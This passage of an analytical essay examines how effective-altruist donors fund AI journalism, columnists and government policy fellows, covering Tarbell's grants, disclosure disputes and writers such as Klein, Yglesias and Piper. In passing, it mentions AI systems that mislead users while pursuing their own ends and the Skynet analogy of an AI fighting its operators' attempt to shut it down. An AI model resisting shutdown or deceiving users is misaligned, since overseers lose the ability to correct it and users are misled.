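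The same post described the fellowship's graduates as people who would "shape how the world understands transformative AI". Tarbell wants to influence coverage of AI but says it does not want to control the conclusions reporters reach. These aims are compatible, but Tarbell's choice of reporters can affect both the coverage and its conclusions.

### Who pays

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists 17 grants to the center from 2022 to 2026, totalling $25,993,457. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million, or 89%. Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million, including $807,000 in September 2026, and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave $593,334. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or about 0.6%.

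A database of AI safety grants will tend to miss donors from outside that field. For example, the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and the Casey & Family Foundation. But the missing gifts would have to total about $20 million to reduce Coefficient's share to half, so it is safe to say that Coefficient gave most of the money.

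Tarbell's dependence on Coefficient is more than four times the 20% limit that GiveWell sets for itself. A firewall can stop Coefficient from suggesting a story, but everyone at Tarbell must know that it could not stay its present size if Coefficient lost interest. That gives them a reason to keep Coefficient satisfied with the programme as a whole, even if nobody ever discusses an article.

The records are also unusually clear about the funder's motive. One early grant, of $999,000, went to Training for Good, an organisation Crosson had co-founded, to support the fellowship and the organisation's own running costs. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* reproduces the funder's description, which places the grant in its programme for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The money therefore had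 a documented connection to catastrophic risk from the beginning, unlike Rockefeller's grant to Vox, which had no such purpose. The description is not evidence about what any fellow wrote.

The smaller donors show how closely funders, reporters and sources can overlap. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety lab Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 gift through Manifund. He explained that several Tarbell reporters had approached him for articles, and that they had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with. Hobbhahn is well placed to judge whether a reporter has understood his work. He was also a source who was helping to fund the people who interviewed him, and his gift was exactly at the level above which Tarbell promises to name donors. (Manifund published it anyway.)

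In September 2026, Tarbell returned all $28,650 it had raised on Manifund because the site had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The database still counts these gifts. They made up about 0.1 per cent of Tarbell's recorded funding, so returning them is weak evidence of how Tarbell would respond if Coefficient did something it disliked.

In a November 2025 review reproduced by Manifund, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has advised Tallinn's fund on grants, was unsure whether AI journalism needed more money or whether people who wanted to do it needed fellowships. He had no trouble finding AI reporting to read. He still thought Tarbell could use more funding. If his doubt is right, though, some fellows would have covered AI anyway, and the grants had less effect on what was published than on who paid for it.

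### Grants to whole newsrooms

In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund newsrooms as well as individual reporters. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, first reported the plan and described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". Tarbell plans to distribute at least $10 million through the new fund by the end of 2027. The money can pay for reporting teams and investigative units at existing outlets, or for new ventures. Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, but a few may reach several million.

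The first $730,000 went to two projects connected with NPR, the American public radio network. *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, received $480,000. The two had hosted *Hard Fork*, a technology podcast at *The New York Times*. NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000 to expand its reporting on how AI affects politics and money.

The new fund is much larger than Tarbell's earlier grantmaking, though exactly how much larger is uncertain. Abu-Fadel puts the earlier grants at about $400,000 over four years, which would make the new fund 25 times as big. That figure appears in a summary of Semafor's interview with Crosson; an AI system drafted the summary and human editors revised it. But in its 2025 appeal, Tarbell mentioned $350,000 in grants for that year alone and a plan to double an annual budget of $400,000 in 2026. Either Tarbell gave much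 less than it had planned, or the four-year figure is incomplete. Even if Tarbell had met its target of $800,000 a year, the new fund would raise the annual rate about tenfold.

Tarbell has published what it wants to pay for. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, gives the priorities:

- accountability reporting on the companies that build the most advanced AI
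- investigations of lobbying and campaign finance
- AI policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union
- reports of incidents involving AI
- explainers and analysis
- AI's potential to transform society
- developments in China
- effects on jobs.

In the summer of 2026, the Tarbell Center offered smaller grants of up to $20,000 to individual reporters for a similar list of topics, plus AI in governments and armed forces (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*).

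Neither list mentions extinction, and most of the topics are ones a good technology editor would choose. Both lists lean towards the largest developers and the politics of regulating them. Copyright, data-centre electricity and discrimination by algorithms have no headings, although a reporter could fit some of these under accountability or policy. Applicants who need money will propose projects that match the listed topics, so Tarbell influences which projects exist even though recipients make every editorial decision afterwards.

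The new grants also create a different kind of dependence, because a new show that loses its founding grant may have to close or cut staff, while a newsroom that loses its Tarbell fellow loses only one junior reporter. The show's hosts therefore have more reason to think about renewal. Roose told Semafor that Newton had earlier worked with Tarbell through his newsletter, Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions. Platformer was one of the hosts for the class of 2025. Roose's account is consistent with everything else host newsrooms have reported about Tarbell's conduct, but he had just accepted its money, and a funder can influence which subjects are covered without interfering with articles.

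Tarbell also publishes its own journalism. *Transformer*, a newsletter for people who make decisions about AI, grew out of Shakeel Hashim's Tarbell residency. Hashim is a former news editor at *The Economist*, and the newsletter had more than 6,000 subscribers by September 2025. According to *Transformer*'s *Editorial standards and ethics*, Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and the publication starts from the belief that society may be close to developing AI that will radically change the world and could endanger it. *Transformer* bars its staff from owning shares in companies they cover and promises to disclose its ties when it reports on its funders.

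Such openness is easier for a newsletter than for a fellowship. *Transformer*'s readers can read its statement of views, but someone reading a fellow's article in *Time* sees only the names of the magazine and the reporter, unless the magazine explains who pays the reporter's salary.

### The NBC News story

The weakness in this arrangement became public in the autumn of 2025. NBC News reported that OpenAI had made a series of legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the nonprofits included the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, the company objected to the reporting's funding rather than its content. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

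OpenAI was right that NBC should have told readers this from the start. The institute was a party to the dispute and had helped fund the organisation that paid the reporter. Its share of Tarbell's money was tiny, and nobody has produced evidence that it influenced the story or knew about it in advance, but readers should be able to judge such a tie for themselves. An editor who thinks the tie is harmless can say so in the disclosure. Adding the disclosure late also hurt NBC more than adding it promptly would have, because it made OpenAI look as if it had uncovered something.

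Crosson answered that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy and that Tarbell never directs coverage. He found it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell similarly told Tani that OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy instead of looking at itself. This is a good reply to doubts about the article's accuracy, because who paid the reporter has no bearing on whether OpenAI's lawyers sent the demands.

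It is a weaker reply to the complaint about disclosure, because that complaint can be justified even when every fact in a story is correct. It also doesn't address whether NBC would have pursued the subject without a fellow. Reporters at many outlets would want a story about a powerful company using lawyers against its critics. But a fellow who had spent three months studying the AI industry may have noticed it sooner, or had better contacts among the nonprofits. If so, the fellowship influenced the news as its donors hoped, without anyone breaching a firewall.

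Coefficient Giving's communications director, Naina Bajekal, said the organization has no involvement in coverage decisions. She described its belief that AI offers enormous benefits and could also pose unprecedented risks as "a common-sense view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". That description fits the belief in this general form, but leaders of both parties in the United States disagree sharply about how large the risks are and what to do about them, and reporters on this beat have to cover those questions.

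OpenAI, which declined to comment to Tani, also funds journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), Tofel counts $25 million in cash that the company has given to American newsrooms.

Tani credited Tarbell's fellows with legitimate scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. That counts against the theory that the programme protects Anthropic, the company closest to its donors. But he thought editors should hesitate to accept reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view when public trust in the press is so low. Semafor, his employer, had taken a fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. When Tani asked a prominent specialist in media ethics for an opinion, the specialist declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

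### Jasmine Sun and The New York Times

A dispute in November 2026 concerned a different funder. In *NYTimes*, a post on the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) accused *The New York Times* of failing to disclose "Anthropic funding" behind Jasmine Sun, its new opinion writer on AI. The money came from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. An announcement by Omidyar Network confirms that Sun, an independent writer with a newsletter about AI, was one of its Reporters in Residence.

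For the winter 2026 round of its reporters-in-residence programme, Omidyar Network offered experienced freelancers $8,000 a month for six months and $2,000 for travel, according to *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, a notice on an EA jobs board. The reporters were to publish a story each month and keep full editorial independence. A listing there doesn't make Omidyar an EA funder. Omidyar's stated interests include market concentration, workers' power and digital inclusion, which are closer to the concerns of people who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program* lists among its earlier residents Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry who writes mainly about labour, and Garrison Lovely, who writes about AI risk.

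"Anthropic funding" is therefore a misleading description. Omidyar Network states that it receives no funding for the residencies. Readers may well want to know whether a foundation owns shares in an AI company, just as they might want to know about McClave's gifts to Future Perfect, but owning shares does not make the foundation's stipends payments from the company.

Omidyar says it encourages "proactive disclosure" of its support. Like Tarbell's request, this leaves the decision to writers and editors. A recent stipend from an organisation that works on technology policy is relevant to an opinion piece about technology policy. If the *Times* left it out, readers have a fair complaint about disclosure, and one accurate sentence about Omidyar would resolve it. Strom's version makes that sentence harder to get, because the newspaper can truthfully deny the claim about Anthropic without discussing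 the residency.

### What the fellows write

Judging whether Tarbell changes the news requires looking beyond disputes over single articles. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, tried to examine the work as a whole in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed stories by the class of 2025 and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. It concluded that donors were paying to place reporters who amplified their concerns.

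The topics only partly fit that conclusion. The *Examiner* found stories about AI models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends, a central worry of the AI safety movement. But it also found stories about chatbots and eating disorders, cheating, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. Reporters with no connection to effective altruism regularly cover these subjects, and some are favourites of the movement's critics. The range looks more like what Bernath says editors will accept than like a campaign about extinction.

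The review doesn't count the stories on each topic or explain how it assigned stories to topics. It also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether fellows write about safety more often than staff reporters in the same newsrooms. When the *Examiner* found favourable stories about AI, it pointed out that the same fellows also wrote negative ones. For example, a fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported on a Chinese company's gains from AI and, a few days later, on a study of flattery by chatbots and its effects on mental health. Most technology reporters would show the same mixture. The *Examiner* also argued that negative headlines about AI often suit effective altruists, but by that reasoning almost any critical reporting on the industry would count as evidence.

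Its strongest point was about money rather than topics. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow had started. When a newsroom shrinks, a reporter whom someone else pays is cheap to keep, so funded subjects can take up a growing share of the news even if the number of funded reporters stays the same. (The review also mentioned Open Philanthropy's grant to *The Argument*, a magazine with no part in the fellowship.)

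A proper comparison would use all the AI stories that host newsrooms published during a placement. Researchers would pair each fellow with a staff reporter of similar experience on the same beat and remove the bylines from the stories. At least two people would separately code every story, recording its main subject, whether it mentioned catastrophic risk, whom it quoted and whether those sources shared a funder with Tarbell. The researchers would publish the coding rules in advance and report how often the coders agreed.

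That would show whether fellows write differently from their colleagues, but a difference could come from selection, training or the assignments editors give them. Tarbell's files could help separate these causes, because each year newsrooms interview some candidates they reject, and some of those people get reporting jobs elsewhere. If the rejected candidates write much as the fellows do, Tarbell is mainly choosing people with a certain outlook. If the fellows write more about catastrophic risk, the training or the placement is the more likely cause.

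To learn whether the fellowship changes an outlet's overall coverage, researchers would need to compare how coverage changed at host outlets and at outlets without a fellow. Suppose the share of AI stories that mention catastrophic risk rose from 10% to 18% at the hosts and from 10% to 15% elsewhere. The estimated effect would be three percentage points, not eight, because the share also rose five points at outlets without a fellow. Fellows could write a great deal about catastrophic risk and still have no effect on overall coverage if staff reporters would otherwise have written the same stories.

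One class is probably too small for a firm answer. Suppose the researchers compared 16 fellows with 16 colleagues, each group produced 432 stories in nine months (three per person per month), and about a fifth of the stories mentioned catastrophic risk. If every story were independent, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be just under three percentage points. But one person's stories resemble each other, and even a modest correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the error to about five points. A real gap of ten points would then be barely distinguishable from chance. Combining several classes would give a much clearer result, and the necessary articles are already accumulating in public archives as a new class starts each year.

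## Centrist columnists on AI risk: who was funded and who was persuaded

The phrase "EA-funded columns" implies that donors paid for opinions. That is easier to check for columnists than for Tarbell's fellows, because columnists publish signed opinions on known dates. If a writer was already warning about AI before receiving any money, the funding did not cause those warnings, although it may have paid for more of them. Writers can also belong to effective altruism or have friends in it without being funded, and those ties may matter more than funding.

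### Ezra Klein and the survey of AI researchers

Ezra Klein, who helped start Future Perfect, has been an opinion columnist at *The New York Times* since 2021. There is no public record of an EA funder paying for his column or podcast. His tie to the movement is his outlook, since Piper described him as an effective altruist in 2019.

Klein's best-known column on AI appeared on 12 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. *This Changes Everything* (Klein, 2023) compared the moment with the early weeks of Covid, when lockdowns were clearly coming but anyone who told their family to stock up on toilet paper still sounded mad. Klein thought people badly underestimated how fast AI was improving. He did not predict extinction, but he wrote that humanity would have to adapt much faster or make a "collective, enforceable decision" to slow AI down.

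Klein cited a 2022 survey of AI experts to show that the danger was more than a fringe worry. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and, as a result, go extinct or suffer a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

Klein's figure is accurate, but a few different answers could have changed it. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, wrote to thousands of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Different respondents got different versions of the question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, but 10% for the version Klein quoted, which covered only a loss of human control. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so if a group is split almost evenly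 between answers of 5% or less and answers of 10% or more, a few responses can decide which figure becomes the median.

The median also hid deep disagreement. On a broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 48% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, while 25% put it at zero. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, on the 2023 edition of the survey, reported the objection that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the idea. The quarter of 2022 respondents who answered zero are evidence against a strong version of that objection, but a question can still nudge people who have no firm view.

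Within two weeks the *Times* ran a guest essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin that relied on the same survey. In the excerpt posted as *On the hazards of artificial intelligence* (2023), they asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a crash. Aircraft engineers can inspect the plane and check the record of earlier flights, whereas the researchers surveyed were guessing about machines that nobody had built. The essay described the respondents as people behind the leading AI companies, although AI Impacts had chosen them for their conference papers.

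Near the end of his column, Klein quoted Katja Grace, whom he called "an A.I. safety researcher", on why people think a slowdown is hopeless. Grace had also led the survey that produced the column's main statistic. Open Philanthropy had given AI Impacts several grants, so an EA funder helped pay for that statistic, though it paid Klein nothing. Columnists often use foundation-funded research, and AI Impacts publishes its results for anyone to check. But Klein did not tell readers that the survey and the quotation came from the same researcher.

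Klein's account of how he came round is mostly about people he met. He moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018 and tried to spend time regularly with people who worked on AI. He found their culture very strange, and his reaction was often that "these people are nuts". He considered whether AI was another craze like cryptocurrency and decided it wasn't, because crypto's promises were always about the future, while AI could already do remarkable things.

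When Klein invited questions for his podcast that spring, listeners asked "overwhelmingly" about AI, according to the *New York Times* episode *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023). In *On taking AI risk seriously*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader praised Klein's column for making an abstract subject vivid to people with other worldviews.

In March 2025, Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI. Klein told listeners that people from AI laboratories and government kept coming to him to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do almost any mental work a person can, was only a few years away. He had come to believe them, and wanted to know what the government had done to prepare. In October 2025 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just published a book arguing that superintelligence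 would kill everyone. Klein pressed him on how today's failures, where models do things their makers did not intend, could lead to extinction.

A year later, on 9 October 2026, Klein interviewed one of the best-known opponents of that view, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, for the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a new species. Narayanan and Kapoor think a very capable system would still need access, resources and permission before it could do much in the world. Klein has been worried about AI since at least 2023, but this interview would have been of little use to a donor paying for advocacy.

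### Matthew Yglesias and *The Terminator*

Matthew Yglesias, who founded Vox with Klein, now sells subscriptions to his newsletter, Slow Boring. Yglesias (2026) recounted in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* how he came to the subject. In March 2021 he had Piper on the podcast *The Weeds* to make the case for caring about AI safety. Soon afterwards he talked with Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, about Karnofsky's turn towards AI. Yglesias had known him for years and always taken him seriously. Their friendship is a clear tie to effective altruism, and potentially a strong one, but Karnofsky had no need to pay a columnist who already trusted his judgement.

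AI safety researchers tend to dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*, and Piper reacted very badly when Yglesias made one. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, Yglesias (2022) argued that they should embrace the comparison. He was thinking of Skynet, the military computer system that decides all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war, rather than the android with a shotgun that most people remember. Millions of people have already seen Omohundro's argument about shutdown illustrated in the second film, where Skynet's operators are alarmed by how fast it is learning and try to shut it down, and it fights back.

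Yglesias also thought the films were right about politics. In the second, the heroes destroy the research programme that would have created Skynet, but in the third they learn that they have only delayed its creation, because rival armies keep competing. He concluded that an American ban on AI research would give China the lead, and that someone would have to solve the technical problem of making a superintelligent system safe.

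Yglesias's Slow Boring article on AI risk included admissions that a disciplined campaigner would have left out. He told readers that he had "kinda skimmed" Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and was not sure public awareness of AI risk was important. He wrote the article partly because a student who wanted to work on AI safety had complained that his classmates had barely heard of it. The student thought that Yglesias, "as a takes guy", should do something.

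Yglesias's later writing has made AI risk sound more ordinary. In *What the AI debate is really about* (2024), he objected to sorting people into "doomers" and optimists, because few of those who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed. He pointed out that people who want rules for power stations are not "electricity doomers". This is a good reply to name-calling, but the comparison leaves out the possibility that the machine might resist its regulators, which is the strangest part of the argument about AI risk.

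When Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned in September 2026 and warned of extinction, Yglesias "honestly didn't think much of it". The resignation became a huge national story, and he blamed his misjudgement on being too familiar with the issue after five years of talking to people in AI safety.

### Kelsey Piper at The Argument

Piper joined *The Argument* as a staff writer when it launched in August 2025, and Yglesias writes a column for it. Tani (2025) reported in *The left gets a new publication* that *The Argument*'s founder, Jerusalem Demsas, had left *The Atlantic* to make the case for liberalism against the populist right.

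In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Piper reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. She agreed with them that a superintelligence with its own goals could destroy humanity, and explained why with an example from raising children. A five-year-old who plans to trick a parent usually fails because the child doesn't know what will give the plan away, and people trying to contain a much cleverer machine would be in the same position.

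Piper was less convinced by the rest. The book argues that it is nearly impossible to give such a system acceptable aims, and she was still uncertain about this after reading it. In her view, it also barely defended its assumptions that nobody can build a machine that is brilliant at answering questions without also giving it long-term goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for clearer warnings. She guessed that current projects would produce systems that are superhuman in some respects but far from a general superintelligence. She still thought governments should stop companies from trying to build superintelligence, because the companies' leaders openly say they want to.

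The Washington Examiner called this a positive review. Piper shared the authors' alarm but called the book "the most frustrating one I've read in several years". Her conclusion had changed since 2018, from asking readers to support research to wanting to forbid the attempt by 2025. She says in a footnote that she knows and likes Yudkowsky, but the footnotes do not mention her earlier donations to MIRI, which she had disclosed in the Vox explainer.

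The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, also by Piper, is about more immediate harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. In the magazine's own poll, 79% of voters said that companies should definitely or probably be liable when people follow a chatbot's advice and come to harm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared this to blaming the maker of an electric motor for a bomb someone built with it. Piper answered that a chatbot is a finished product, shaped by thousands of design decisions and sold as a substitute for human judgement. She did not go as far as the 75% of voters who wanted to hold AI medical advice to a doctor's standard. She wrote that a chatbot can save a life by telling someone to go to hospital, and that strict liability might make companies stop it from giving any advice.

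### Open Philanthropy's investment

Open Philanthropy put $1 million into The Argument in June 2025, two months before it launched. In its newsletter that November, Open Philanthropy (2025) said the investment was "to support journalism on policies related to abundance, progress, and economic growth". It listed its AI safety grants separately. Demsas told Tani that she had raised about $4 million at a valuation of $20 million, so Open Philanthropy supplied about a quarter of the round and probably owns around 5% of the company. The other investors include Arnold Ventures and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

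The money came through the Abundance and Growth Fund, where Dylan Matthews now works. Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth* lists housing, innovation, clean energy and clinical trials among its subjects, but not AI risk. Good Ventures planned to contribute about $20 million a year to the fund, and other donors were to supply the rest.

Critics can reasonably answer that the stated purpose of general funding matters little. A magazine that receives $1 million for housing articles can spend other money on AI articles, and its editors may hope for a second investment from the largest funder of AI safety. The fund could have foreseen AI coverage, because The Argument lists AI governance among its subjects and Piper was one of its first hires. The Examiner mentioned the $1 million alongside three articles: the review, the one on liability, and *ChatGPT and the end of learning*.

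The other explanation is that the writers already held these views. Piper made the case for taking AI risk seriously in 2018, with Rockefeller funding, and Yglesias was discussing it with her in 2021. Four in five voters support AI liability, so donors are hardly needed to explain the writers' support. Some of the magazine's other backers would have wanted different articles. It received a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen, a prominent sceptic of the extinction argument. Piper's call to forbid superintelligence also went further than Open Philanthropy, whose leaders had just published essays on why they fund work on AI's benefits as well as its risks.

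The dates support the second explanation for Piper and Yglesias. The goodwill theory is harder to dismiss for editors, who choose what to commission and how often. Three articles are thin evidence, however, because The Argument promises paying subscribers at least five a week, or more than 60 in its first three months, and the Examiner picked examples without counting the rest. A better test would be whether writers with no record on AI before they joined moved towards the investor's views.

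An investor can also find people it already agrees with and help them keep publishing, a simpler effect that both explanations leave out. Open Philanthropy's money could have given Piper more readers without changing her mind, although she had a large audience at Vox and might well have written the same articles there.

The case that the investment should have been disclosed is stronger than the case that it influenced what was written. Neither the review nor the article on liability mentions Open Philanthropy in its text or footnotes. A funder that pays for work on AI policy owns part of a magazine that publishes opinions on AI policy, and one sentence would have been enough to disclose this. The programmes have also become less separate. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to lead both its work on American AI policy and the Abundance and Growth Fund. He was hired too late to have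 affected the original investment, but his dual role would matter if The Argument asked the fund for more money.

Critics on the left had a different worry. *A Losing "Argument"* (Silverman, 2025) attacked the magazine in *The Nation* as a new example of the old alliance between neoliberalism and Washington journalism. On the abundance agenda, at least, the magazine's output plainly matches the investor's stated purpose.

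### Roose, Newton and "AI realism"

Kevin Roose and Casey Newton began covering AI almost by accident. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) recalled that they pitched their *New York Times* podcast in 2021 as a show about cryptocurrency. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after the first episode. In February 2023 Roose published a long and disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Newton credits with bringing AI safety into the mainstream. The hosts also had a commercial reason to keep covering AI, as Newton wrote that "the more we talked about AI, the more people listened."

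Roose also covered AI risk as a news reporter. In May 2023 he wrote the *New York Times* report *A.I. Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, about a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Moskovitz signed it, and Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. Here again, EA money had funded the organisation behind the story rather than the journalist. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also signed, so any technology editor would have run the story.

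Casey Newton and Kevin Roose now call their approach "AI realism". In *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they place themselves between sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Emily Bender, who think language models have critical flaws, and accelerationists, who want the government to spread AI as fast as possible. They take AI lab employees' warnings of catastrophe seriously, but say they have "always resisted being doomer journalists" and want to ask what could go right. Where the middle falls depends on which opposites they choose, and someone halfway between thinking AI is overrated and wanting it built faster can still be quite close to the AI safety movement, which rejects both views.

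Their documented payment from that movement is a 2026 grant from Tarbell to their new show, *Machine Gods*. It came after nearly four years of AI coverage at the *Times*. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Emerson Collective also support the show, and the hosts say funders will have no influence on editorial decisions. Newton has a closer tie to the industry because his fiancé works at Anthropic, which he discloses at the top of his column.

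### Cowen, Noah Smith and other doubters

Many centrist writers heard the same arguments, often from the same people, and rejected them. Two weeks after Klein's column, Cowen argued on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that nobody can foresee where such a major technology will lead. He treated extinction as one remote possibility among many and thought America should press ahead. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many effective altruist readers, replied that if nobody can predict the outcome, nobody can predict that it will be safe. One commenter there called this kind of dispute "null hypothesis football", since each side treats its own view as the default until the other disproves it. Cowen's estimate of AI's abilities has since risen a great deal. In April 2025 he judged that OpenAI's o3 model already counted as AGI, but he still did not advocate slowing down.

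Noah Smith, an economics writer with a large newsletter, talked with AI safety researchers at a Christmas party and was astonished that they found his ideas interesting. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, he wrote that he was "not very afraid" of superintelligence destroying humanity, suggested ways to make that even less likely, and said that something else about AI scared him. He had argued in 2023 that language models would not destroy the human race, but by early 2026 he was more worried, chiefly that AI could help someone engineer a pathogen. A person can fear this kind of misuse without believing that AI will pursue goals of its own.

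Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, has come to share some of the safety movement's political positions, though he rejects its main premise. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he argued that thinkers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom spent years exploring a hypothetical, and that many people in their circle began to treat it as a forecast after ChatGPT. This is a fair account of how the idea spread, but a hypothetical can become a reasonable forecast when the technology improves, as AI has. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport now wants outside intervention against the laboratories because he thinks their pursuit of superintelligence leads them to run reckless experiments.

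Others are not persuaded. The political writer Michael Lind (2026) also compares AI risk to Covid in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, but his title suggests that he sees the pandemic as a case of overreaction, whereas Klein saw it as a case of reacting too late.

| Writer | Main outlet | Documented tie to effective altruism | Position on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezra Klein | *The New York Times* | Piper named him as an effective altruist in 2019; no known payment | Serious; adapt faster or slow AI down |
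| Matthew Yglesias | Slow Boring; The Argument | Friendship with Karnofsky; since 2025, a column in a magazine part-owned by Open Philanthropy | Serious; favours regulation and dislikes the "doomer" label |
| Kelsey Piper | The Argument, formerly Vox | Calls herself an effective altruist; works for the same magazine | Serious; would forbid superintelligence |
| Kevin Roose | *Machine Gods*, formerly *The New York Times* | Tarbell grant to the show, 2026 | Takes warnings seriously; "AI realism" |
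| Casey Newton | Platformer; *Machine Gods* | Same grant; Platformer hosted a Tarbell fellow | As Roose |
| Tyler Cowen | *Marginal Revolution* | No known payment | Expects very capable AI; doubts the extinction argument |
| Noah Smith | Noahpinion | No known payment | Doubts extinction by superintelligence; fears engineered pathogens |

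## Funded advisers in Congress, federal agencies and the British government

An adviser in a senator's office can influence AI law more directly than a columnist can, because the adviser may write the first draft of a bill. Since 2022, EA donors have helped to pay for such advisers in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that supports staff in government offices roughly as Tarbell supports journalists in newsrooms. Who worked in which office is fairly easy to find out, but there is much less evidence that an adviser changed a law or an order. The best of that evidence concerns the RAND Corporation, a think tank, rather than Horizon's fellows.

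### How Horizon places its fellows

Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, got the idea while hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that people who understood the technology often had no policy experience, so hiring them was risky, and he knew of few programmes that could train them. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, incubated a fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Zwetsloot says he ran the fellowship independently. He then set up Horizon as a separate nonprofit.

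Open Philanthropy published the names, backgrounds and hosts of the first 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate; ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Three had worked at research centres concerned with existential or long-term risk, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford. But Michael Yang and Krystal Jackson had worked on subjects that critics often accuse the movement of neglecting. Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity in public technology, and Jackson had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau.

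Horizon has been choosing its 2027 class this autumn. According to its announcement in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. The fellows train part-time and online from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

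In April and May each fellow decides which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps fellows prepare for interviews. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place. During the placement, the host directs the work and Horizon pays the salary, so a Senate office can have a full-time AI specialist for up to two years without spending its staff budget.

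The base salary is $130,000 for fellows with at least three years' experience or a doctorate, up from $105,000 in 2023. Senior fellows, a new category for people with at least 12 years' experience, get at least $190,000. Junior fellows get $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. All fellows also receive $17,000 in place of benefits.

Horizon says it has more than 100 fellows and alumni, and that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. Its fellows have worked at the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In the summer of 2026 Horizon also recruited for a faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. According to Opportunity Desk, it places people in executive branch offices to work on AI security.

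Horizon is well connected in Republican Washington, even though Trump officials attack EA by name. It runs a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Harvard FAS Career Services' *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists the White House science office and the Heritage Foundation among the places where the previous year's participants now work or are affiliated.

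### Donors and conflict rules

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's November 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon's other early supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

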